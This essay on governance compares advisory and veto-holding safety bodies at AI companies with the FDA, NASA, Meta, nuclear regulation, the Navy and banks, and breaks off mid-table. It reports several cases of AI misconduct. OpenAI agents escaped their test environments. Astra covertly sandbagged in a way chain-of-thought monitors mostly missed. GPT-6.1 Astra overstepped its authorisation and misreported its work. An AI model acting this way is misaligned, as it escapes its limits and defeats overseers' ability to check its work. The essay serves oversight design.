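When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it also paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI based its conclusion on test results and "expert assessments". It did not name the experts or mention the Safety Advisory Group, and the public doesn't know who recommended the pause or which executive ordered it.

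Leaders also had less choice than the word "advice" suggests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards for Critical models even during development. Leaders could have argued that the evidence was too weak to treat the model as Critical. Once they accepted that it might be, continuing as before would have been hard to reconcile with a published rule. The pause is therefore better evidence for setting limits in advance than for letting an executive decide after hearing advice.

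The safety measures delayed research and used computing power, though their effects are hard to separate from those of the Hugging Face break-in. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of Astra workloads. It restarted the large run on 28 August. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not put a figure on the cost.

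OpenAI's leaders may have wanted a pause anyway. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, counted at least three times in the preceding three weeks when OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments. Another escape, by a model better at hacking, could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution".

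John Strand, who owns a security company, was less impressed. In *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026), he points out that the same firms had been warning others about the need for safeguards for more than a year without adopting them. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) called the pause possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns, so there is little to compare it with.

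### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It launched the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

OpenAI did disclose who advised on this decision and who made it. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an internal Safeguards Report informed both the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. This suggests that the group supported the launch. But OpenAI did not publish the recommendation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group attached conditions, whether leaders accepted all of them, or whether any member disagreed.

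OpenAI probably did more to make the model safe than it would have if it cared only about this quarter's sales. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, although its September posts do not give the original release date. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first, and warned customers that safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It also extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of the model with tools, which it said came at "significant compute cost".

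However, leaders released Astra with a known weakness in one of its safeguards, the monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). In one test, staff told Astra to do badly on purpose on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly.

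The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had too little time to complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. In its defence, OpenAI said that the model hid its reasoning when instructed to, and that in other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. That may be a good reason to launch, but an adviser might equally have asked for another month of work on the monitors. If one did, OpenAI has not published the request.

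### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the October launch of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users. Jain explained the decision to reporters, but she may not have recommended or made it. OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly who did either, or published any estimate of the lost revenue.

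Of the three cases, this one best supports relying on advice. Overstepping instructions is not in itself one of the dangers that the Preparedness Framework tracks, although respect for permissions is also a safeguard in a model this good at hacking. So the framework probably did not dictate the decision, and just before a developer conference, leaders gave up a product they had planned to put into ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex.

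The company may have held the model back for less flattering reasons. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, and business customers might have dropped it. A launch would also have been embarrassing, because Sam Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so the company gave up only the new model's improvement over it. By 17 November the company had published a system card for GPT-6.2, so customers who expected the new model in October waited between two and a half and seven weeks for a replacement.

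OpenAI also confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Without that report, the public might never have learned of a case that reflects well on the company.

| Decision | Who recommended it | Who decided | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause some work on Astra (August) | Not published | Not published | Research delays, with no figure |
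| Release GPT-6 Astra with safeguards (September) | Safety Advisory Group, in a recommendation that OpenAI has not published | OpenAI's leadership | Weeks of delay, extra monitoring and restricted access, with no figure |
| Drop GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Not published | Not published | An October launch, with no figure |

### How a public record can mislead

None of these cases shows a leader yielding to unwelcome advice, because outsiders cannot see whether the advice was unwelcome. None shows a leader rejecting advice either, but a company has much more reason to announce its restraint than to announce that it ignored a warning.

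Suppose a safety body makes ten costly recommendations and leaders follow five. The company announces four of those five, and one of the rejections leaks. Outsiders then know of five cases, four of them followed, and may conclude that leaders follow the advice 80% of the time when the true rate is 50%. If leaders would have made the same choice without the advice in three of the five cases where they followed it, the advice changed only two of the ten decisions.

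OpenAI has published an account of one such rejection. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company wrote that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its formal tests and a user trial had looked good, so it launched the update. It began withdrawing the update three days later and described the launch as "the wrong call".

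The testers had no veto, and their warning was vague, which made it easy to discount when the numbers were favourable. Delay would have done little harm, since this was an update to a model that people were already using. But OpenAI disclosed the warning only because the launch had gone wrong in public. When leaders reject a warning and nothing goes wrong, nobody has to write an explanation, and some of those warnings will have been mistaken. The known rejections therefore make advisers look more reliable than they are. The known acceptances are also a skewed sample, because they make leaders look more willing to follow advice than they are.

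### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an outside ethics board that could only advise, though it could state its objections in public. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being.

In the spring of 2022, Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would use a drone armed with a Taser where they might otherwise fire a gun. The members voted eight to four against it. They thought the company might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a trial would need and started writing a public report.

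On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon chief executive Rick Smith announced that the company would develop Taser drones. The drones could be stationed in schools and other public places and linked to live surveillance cameras. Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board said in their resignation statement that, before the announcement, they had pleaded with the company to pull back. Smith paused the project within days, describing the drone as an idea rather than a product.

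In this case, both the advice and the chief executive's decision to reject it are on record. The public reaction, of which the resignations were a large part, probably stopped the project. This fits the economic models in which an adviser changes a leader's mind by resigning at a personal sacrifice, but the resignations had a great effect only because the members were well-known outsiders with other jobs. A salaried safety researcher who leaves a company gives up much more and may attract less attention.

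Axon's earlier decision to follow its board's advice looks like weaker evidence because Smith had his own reason to hold back in 2019. Face recognition did not yet work well on body cameras, as the company acknowledged at the time. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could recognise faces from a watch list. Axon had followed the board's advice for six years, but during those years the product was also worse and would have been harder to sell.

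### The night before the Challenger launch

Leaders can also avoid rejecting advice by getting the advisers to change it. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, held a teleconference with NASA managers about the next morning's launch of Challenger. The engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the joints between each booster's segments. Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest joint on any previous flight, and the forecast was far colder.

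According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, NASA manager George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. So in practice, Thiokol could have stopped the launch by standing firm. Its managers asked for a few minutes to talk among themselves. One of them, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch despite the engineers' continuing objections, and one signed the recommendation.

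Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people aboard. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". It also found that the NASA officials who gave final approval had not heard about the original recommendation or the engineers' opposition. The commission thought these officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

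NASA's paperwork would suggest that the agency followed its contractor's advice in launching Challenger, because the contractor reversed its initial recommendation against the launch. Records at an AI company could be misleading in the same way. If executives send a recommendation back until the safety body revises it, the file will contain a favourable recommendation and a matching approval. A useful record would have to include the first draft and the names of those who still objected.

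Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, gave NASA a second, vaguer warning that morning, saying it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. NASA did not treat this as a refusal. The commission found that the ice had not caused the accident and that Rockwell's position was ambiguous, but it criticised NASA for seeming to require a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. Under that burden of proof, an adviser who says the evidence is inconclusive, as an honest adviser often must, loses the argument. NASA gave its engineers a separate line of authority only after losing another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

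### How often the FDA departs from its advisers

Single cases cannot show how often leaders follow safety advice. The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, offers better evidence because its committees of outside experts usually vote in public and the agency's decisions are also public. The committees cannot block a drug, since the agency's regulations give the commissioner sole discretion over what to do with their advice.

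Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in the *Milbank Quarterly*, found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) departed from its advisory committees' recommendations 22% of the time from 2008 to 2015. In about three-quarters of those cases, the FDA was more restrictive than the committee. Daval and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Health Forum*, found that the agency's decisions agreed with 88% of committee votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The agency approved new drugs 97% of the time when a committee favoured them, but withheld approval only 67% of the time when a committee opposed them.

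The two studies' results differ on whether the agency is stricter or more lenient than its advisers. The studies cover different years and may have classified partial agreement differently, since approval for a narrower group of patients can count as agreement or disagreement. The second result matters more for a safety body. The 88% overall agreement consists mostly of cases where the committee and the agency both favored approval. A third of the drugs that committees opposed still reached the market, though some may have done so after their makers supplied more evidence.

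The same arithmetic applies to AI companies. Suppose a safety body reviews 100 launches and objects to ten. Leaders approve the other 90 and override half of the objections. They agree with the body 95% of the time, but they accept only half of its objections, the only advice that would take a veto to enforce. A company that reports only its overall rate of agreement would therefore reveal very little about how its leaders respond to objections.

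The agency also decides which drugs to bring before a committee, except where the law requires a referral or an explanation. Daval and colleagues counted 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. A rate of agreement covers only the decisions that reached the advisers, so it has to be read alongside the number of decisions that never did.

The best-known departure from a committee's advice concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, the committee considered whether one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The agency approved the drug in June 2021 on a different ground. The drug reduced deposits of a protein in the brain, and the agency thought this effect was reasonably likely to help patients. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later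 co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024.

The comparison with AI is limited because the agency does not sell the drugs it approves, and its officials face criticism both for delaying good medicines and for approving bad ones. If it still overrules a third of its committees' objections, a chief executive with a commercial interest in the launch might do so more often. But the officials have their own scientists and may sometimes know better than the committee, whereas a chief executive without comparable expertise has less reason to trust their own judgment.

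### Binding and non-binding rulings at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given its Oversight Board both binding and advisory powers. The board is a group of outside experts, whom Meta pays through a trust, that reviews decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta must follow the board's rulings on those posts unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta may refuse but must respond to publicly within 60 days.

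A 2023 case shows the difference between binding orders and advice. Meta had left up a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened political opponents with violence, because it considered the video newsworthy. Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video, as it was required to, but declined to suspend the accounts, saying this would not be consistent with its policies.

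By 2025, Meta's Oversight Board had made more than 300 policy recommendations, and it reported that Meta had carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of them. That is a good deal of compliance for advice, but the rate can change greatly depending on which responses count as success. The board's categories include full implementation confirmed by published information, partial implementation, reported progress, and work that Meta says it already does but has not published proof of.

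In December 2022, Meta's Oversight Board made 32 recommendations about "cross-check", a system that gave posts by celebrities, politicians and business partners extra review before removal. Meta accepted 26 of them (81%) at least in part, but only 11 (34%) in full. It declined five and kept one under consideration. One of the recommendations it declined was to publicly label the accounts of politicians and certain other users who received this protection.

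Binding power seems to work better, then, but the comparison isn't a fair test. Removing or restoring a single post has almost no effect on Meta's business, while a policy change can affect billions of posts and some of its most valuable users. Meta agreed to be bound only by the decisions that were easy to follow, and kept the board's policy recommendations advisory. If it had agreed to be bound on policy too, it might have complied, or it might have looked for a way out of the agreement.

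Meta has also made large changes without asking its Oversight Board for advice. In January 2025, it announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and looser rules on hateful speech. In April, the board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Meta's duty to answer the board's recommendations did not help in this case, because Meta had not sought any.

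### Telling the regulator why

British nuclear regulation addresses the problem of operators rejecting safety advice in secret. Every licensed nuclear site must have a nuclear safety committee, which advises the operator but can't overrule it. Under condition 13 of the standard site licence, an operator that intends to reject all or part of the committee's advice must notify the Office for Nuclear Regulation as soon as practicable and give its reasons.

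The operator keeps the decision and remains responsible for safety, as supporters of advisory bodies would want. But if it rejects a warning, notice goes to a regulator that has its own inspectors and can order a plant to shut down. An operator with poor reasons for the rejection therefore risks losing the decision altogether. This discourages overrides much as publication would, without making sensitive details public.

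Other parts of the condition make it harder to avoid the rule. The regulator has to approve the committee's terms of reference, and it can specify matters that the operator must refer to the committee. The operator also has to send the regulator a full record of each meeting within 14 days, including the advice given. If managers talked a committee out of an objection during a meeting, as Thiokol's managers reversed their own company's recommendation, the record should show the original objection, but not any pressure managers applied before the meeting. The operator can use a quicker procedure for urgent proposals, but only one that the committee has considered and the regulator has approved in advance.

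Outsiders cannot easily tell how often British operators reject their committees' advice, because the notices go to the regulator and not to the public. A low number would also be hard to interpret, because operators might accept good advice, committees might avoid giving advice they expect operators to reject, or the two might agree because they share a professional culture.

An AI company could adopt a version of this rule without waiting for a law. OpenAI, for example, could require its chief executive to send any rejected recommendation, with reasons, to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Timing would matter more than for most decisions at a nuclear site. A notice due "as soon as practicable" could arrive on the morning of a launch, so the company would need a fixed interval, perhaps five working days, between the notice and the release.

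## Whether the power to block makes its holder independent

A safety body with a veto doesn't have to persuade anyone, but it can block only launches that are submitted to it. In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the public in India without clearance from a board the two companies had created to review such models.

### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Microsoft (2023) described this Deployment Safety Board in a paper for the British government's AI summit. The two companies set up its procedures in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them to. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Staff documented how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, including results from adversarial testing and sometimes from outside evaluators. The board reviewed several frontier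 models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then separately reviewed each product it built on a model, because it could add safeguards at that stage.

Microsoft's description of the board doesn't explain what happened if the board said no, or whether an executive at either company could overrule it. Other evidence suggests that the board's approval was supposed to matter. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman would have had little reason to mention the approvals if they had been optional.

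### The test in India

The fullest account of the India test is an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises their findings. Microsoft tested GPT-4 through its Bing search engine without users' knowledge. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance.

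Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told *The New York Times* that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4. According to Madhyamam, the company confirmed that the tests had used GPT-4 after the *New Yorker* published its investigation. That confirmation does not establish whether OpenAI had advised against the tests.

It is also unclear what Altman knew. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, but also that Altman failed to mention it at a board meeting, after which the director Tasha McCauley heard about it informally. Hagey also faults him for not telling the directors. If Microsoft did keep the test from OpenAI's leaders, Altman may not have known about it when the board met.

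Whoever was at fault, Microsoft could start the test without overruling the safety board, because it ran the search engine and had access to the model. A stronger arrangement would have kept the model out of Microsoft's products until the board recorded its approval, which would have blocked even launches the board didn't know about.

The breach also seems to have had few consequences. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described it as "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft's 2023 statement that the board had reviewed GPT-4 may still have been accurate, since the board could have reviewed the model after the earlier test but before the public launch. But a company that bypasses a review without penalty has little reason to wait for the next one. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes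 a separate occasion on which Microsoft put a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing after OpenAI had warned it of the risks.

### A launch that nearly skipped review

In a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Murati had the model reviewed anyway, according to AI Directory, a website that tracks AI products.

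According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer accused Altman of releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. If Murati was talking about the same model, her testimony supports the claim that Altman misled colleagues but contradicts the claim that no review took place. The jury's verdict doesn't settle the matter, because jurors could reject Musk's claims without deciding whether Altman had misled Murati. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) describes the case as a battle over OpenAI's shift away from its original structure.

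On Murati's account, the safety board got to see the model because a senior executive distrusted what the chief executive had told her. A more junior manager might have taken his word. McCauley testified that the directors also had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. A safety body could rely less on the chief executive's word by keeping its own list of planned launches and hearing directly from the lawyers about any exemption.

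Staff who can block a launch may also find it harder to learn about one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) reproduces an exchange in which Joshua Achiam of OpenAI criticised a call for AI staff to be free to disclose confidential information about risks when other channels had failed. He argued that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff announced that they might scuttle a launch or criticise it afterwards. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. She wrote that colleagues had sought her opinion on launches, knowing that she might delay or stop one, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

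Neither Achiam nor Askell was describing a formal veto, and Achiam was at least as worried about leaks as about blocked launches. But Askell's experience suggests that product teams who expect a fair hearing will talk to someone who can stop them. A rule requiring them to submit every launch for review would make the safety body less dependent on their goodwill.

### Ethics boards that can refuse a study

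American universities and hospitals have had a one-way veto over research for about half a century. Under federal regulations, an institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants, must approve most federally funded studies on humans before they begin. The institution's officials may reject a study the board approved but may not approve one it refused. The board can also suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

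The regulations protect the board's judgement in other ways. The board must have at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not vote on a study in which they have a conflicting interest. When the board refuses a study, it must give the researcher its reasons in writing and a chance to respond.

An institution that ignores its board also risks its federal funding. In 2001, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling a drug in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, and the government briefly suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people. An AI company that bypassed an internal veto would face nothing comparable unless a regulator or court was willing to enforce the veto. Roche's death also shows that a veto is of limited use when its holder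 lacks information about the risks. The ethics board could have stopped the study, but approved it without knowing of reports from the 1950s that the drug could damage the lungs, which the researchers had also missed.

Ethics boards can also cause long delays for little benefit. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006), in *Health Services Research*, submitted one low-risk study to boards at 43 clinics for US military veterans. They had designed the study to qualify for a quick review. Ten boards gave it one, 31 required a full review, one exempted it, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took a median of 286 days, and 798 at the slowest site. The team spent about 4,680 hours on the process, yet only 12% of the sites asked for substantive or procedural changes. Most of the revisions were to the wording of consent forms.

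The study measures the burden of review much better than its benefits, since a board has little harm to prevent in a study that only observes people. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies of American ethics boards and found a good deal about how boards vary, but no good evidence on how well they protect participants. A board can point to the studies it changed, but nobody can observe the injuries that would otherwise have happened, or what a blocked AI model would have done.

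The 43 boards disagreed because each applied the rules on its own. A single safety body at an AI company wouldn't have that problem, but it might treat two similar models differently after its members change. Written reasons would help, because product teams could compare a refusal with earlier decisions and the body would have to explain any difference.

A board with a veto can also depend on the people it is meant to restrain. Commercial ethics boards, for example, can block medical studies but earn fees from the companies whose studies they review. In 2009, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office invented a medical device company and a gel for surgeons to pour into patients' abdomens, then submitted a fake study of the gel to three of these boards. Two refused it, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it.

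Coast had the same formal power as the other two boards, but the applicant could choose its reviewer and paid for the review. The applicant therefore needed only one lenient board to get the study approved. AI executives would have a similar advantage if they could choose which internal council was "appropriate" for a launch, which Google DeepMind's rules do not rule out.

### How the US Navy certifies submarines

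The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is probably the best example of a blocking power that works. The Navy created it in 1963, after the submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive with 129 people aboard. Before a submarine can operate without restrictions, the Navy must certify that its hull will keep water out and that its crew could recover from flooding.

SUBSAFE splits authority three ways. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but may choose only among options that an independent group of engineers has found technically acceptable. A separate safety and quality office checks that the evidence is complete and audits the shipyards. The manager can therefore choose the cheaper of two acceptable repairs, but cannot choose an unacceptable one to save time. This resembles the middle course for AI companies, in which leaders weigh benefits and drawbacks as long as risk stays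 below a fixed ceiling.

The Navy bases certification on what it calls objective quality evidence, meaning facts verifiable by measurement, observation or testing. An engineer's confidence in a weld does not count. The engineers can therefore refuse certification because a record is missing, without showing that the submarine would sink. Before the Challenger launch, NASA managers seemed to expect their contractors to show that the launch was unsafe.

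Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It has lost only one since then, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Early submarines were far more dangerous, so a fairer comparison starts after the Second World War. The Navy lost three submarines at sea between 1946 and 1963, and at that rate it would have lost about ten more by now.

SUBSAFE doesn't account for all of that improvement. Of the three post-war losses, one followed explosions and a fire and another followed a collision, and the programme isn't mainly designed to prevent such accidents. The Navy also improved its submarines and training in other ways. Even so, six decades without the loss of a certified submarine is much better evidence than any AI company can offer for its own arrangements.

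The programme also involves a lot of inspections, paperwork and delays, and it depends on honest records. For more than 30 years, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls. The US Department of Justice said the false results covered nearly half of the high-strength castings the foundry made for the Navy. The Navy spent about $14 million working out whether the affected submarines were safe. Its engineers could have rejected the steel at any time, but they had no reason to because the test results they saw were good.

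AI safety bodies also rely on results that other people produce, and a product team can make those results look good without forging them, by choosing an easy test or by no longer probing a model once its risk score is low enough. The larger obstacle to copying SUBSAFE is that AI companies don't yet have measurements as closely tied to safety as the strength of steel is. Without such measurements, a safety body could refuse almost any model for lack of evidence.

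### NASA after Columbia

NASA looked to SUBSAFE after losing a second space shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch, and the damage let in hot gas as the shuttle returned to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers cancelled the request.

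The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, that would set technical requirements, have the sole power to waive them, and have no responsibility for schedules or costs. The board therefore treated separate funding and freedom from deadlines as part of the power to refuse.

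NASA gave its engineers and safety staff a line of authority separate from its programme managers, and a right to appeal disagreements up to the administrator, who runs the agency. In June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" for the next launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

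NASA's new system made its officials freer to object, but it did not give them a veto over Griffin, who ran the agency. He heard the objections directly, explained his reasons in public and took responsibility for the decision. This was a big improvement on Challenger's last flight, when the managers who approved the launch did not know that engineers opposed it. The improvement came more from a protected right to object than from the power to block.

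The shuttle's later record is little help in judging how much safer the new system made it. NASA lost two of the first 113 missions and none of the next 22. At the earlier rate, the chance of flying 22 missions without a loss would have been about 68%.

### Why nobody stopped work on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. BP was in charge of the well, and Transocean owned the rig and employed much of its crew. Each of the 126 people aboard had the authority to stop work they thought unsafe, in effect a veto, but nobody used it to stop the operation.

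Much of the explanation lies in a pressure test that evening. The crew reduced the pressure inside the well to see whether the cement at the bottom would keep oil and gas out. If the cement was holding, the pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero, but it climbed to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. One crew member attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid elsewhere in the well pressed on the pipe. Investigators later rejected that explanation. The crew repeated the test on a different pipe, where the pressure stayed at zero, and BP's supervisors on the rig accepted the result.

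The supervisors on the Deepwater Horizon had the authority to stop work, but they didn't use it because they had convinced themselves that the well was safe. According to the presidential commission that investigated the spill, neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for testing whether the well was sealed, and government regulations did not require one. If the companies had agreed beforehand to treat any unexplained pressure as a failed test, the supervisors would have had much less room to accept a reassuring explanation. AI companies face the same temptation when a model does unexpectedly well on a dangerous task and someone suggests that the test was faulty.

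A worker who stopped the job and turned out to be wrong would also have publicly cost the companies a great deal of money. The project was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. In a survey on the rig a few weeks earlier, 46% of crew members felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The same reviewers had found the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management, so the company was not obviously reckless.

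When everyone can stop work, no particular person has to check that it is safe to continue. Under joint approval, a named engineer would have had to review the pressure readings and sign off before the crew continued. That engineer might have accepted the bladder theory too, but a specialist onshore who had no part in the delays would have been better placed to question it.

An AI company that lets any employee halt a training run or a launch should not expect that right to replace a safety body. The right is useful when someone notices an obvious danger that others have missed. But most employees see only part of the evidence, and they may reasonably assume that a colleague who has seen more of it would already have spoken up.

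### Risk officers at banks

European banking law protects a risk officer's job and access to directors, but it lets banks decide whether to give the officer a veto. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, a bank cannot remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the directors who supervise management. The officer can also take concerns to those directors without going through the chief executive.

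The European Banking Authority's 2021 guidelines on internal governance allow a bank to give its chief risk officer a veto over decisions made below board level, such as a large loan. The bank should then define what the veto covers, how managers can appeal and how the board becomes involved. Anthropic's policy does not settle any of the equivalent questions for a disagreement between its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer.

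Some evidence suggests that a risk officer's standing affects a bank's losses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in the *Journal of Finance*, scored large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score was based on whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it.

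Reporting lines may matter too. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in the *Journal of Banking & Finance*, found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had higher stock returns and a higher return on equity in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive.

A cautious bank might give its risk officer more status and also make safer loans for other reasons, so neither study proves that the officer caused the difference. Ellul and Yerramilli used several statistical methods to address this and still found a link, but they couldn't assign strong risk officers to banks at random. The two studies also measured status, pay and reporting lines rather than vetoes. They support giving a safety officer a secure and senior position, but offer much less evidence about the power to block.

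Two dismissals show why such protection might matter, although both employers disputed the reasons. Paul Moore was in charge of regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank that dismissed him in 2004. He later told Parliament he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS replied that an independent investigation had found his claims without merit. The bank nearly collapsed in 2008 and needed a rescue. His warning therefore looks perceptive, but this doesn't establish why he was dismissed.

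The other case comes from OpenAI, where Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, wrote a memo criticising the company's protection against espionage and sent it to the board after a security incident. By his account, which Mowshowitz summarises, the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. When the company fired him in 2024, he says, someone told him that the memo was the reason it fired him rather than warning him again. The official reason was that he had leaked information. OpenAI later told *The New York Times* that the concerns he had raised, including with the board, had not led to his dismissal.

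Aschenbrenner had no power over releases, and a veto would not have helped him. If his account is right, he lacked protection when he took a concern to the board. Even if OpenAI's version is right, other employees who heard his story may have become more reluctant to contact the board.

### Protected compliance officers at Facebook

In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, gave some Facebook employees this kind of protection. It had accused the company of deceiving users about their control over their personal data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and to follow a new order for 20 years.

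The order made Facebook appoint compliance officers to run its privacy programme. A committee of independent directors must approve these officers, and only that committee can remove them, so Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, cannot dismiss one for an unwelcome report. He also cannot easily replace the committee's directors. He controls most of the shareholder votes, but removing a director from the committee without cause takes two-thirds of them.

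Facebook also has to review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launch and keep a written record. The compliance officers and Zuckerberg must separately certify to the FTC that the company is following the order, and a false certification can bring civil or criminal penalties. An outside assessor examines the privacy programme every two years and may not rely mainly on what management says about it. The order protects the officers' jobs and provides several sources of information, but it relies on certification and outside enforcement and does not give the officers a veto over products.

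The results are mixed. In May 2023, the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had failed to comply fully with the order, and said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. Meta called the action a political stunt. If the FTC was right, protected officers did not prevent the failures, but the outside assessor did expose problems that an ordinary internal department might have recorded without disclosing.

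The FTC could impose these conditions because it had a legal case against Facebook. An AI company could adopt most of them voluntarily, but would find it harder to copy the threat of prosecution for a false certificate, which gives an officer a strong personal reason not to sign one.

### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs compare

The table compares the powers of two bodies at OpenAI and one officer at Anthropic, and applies the four tests of independence to each.

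| | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
|---|---|---|---|
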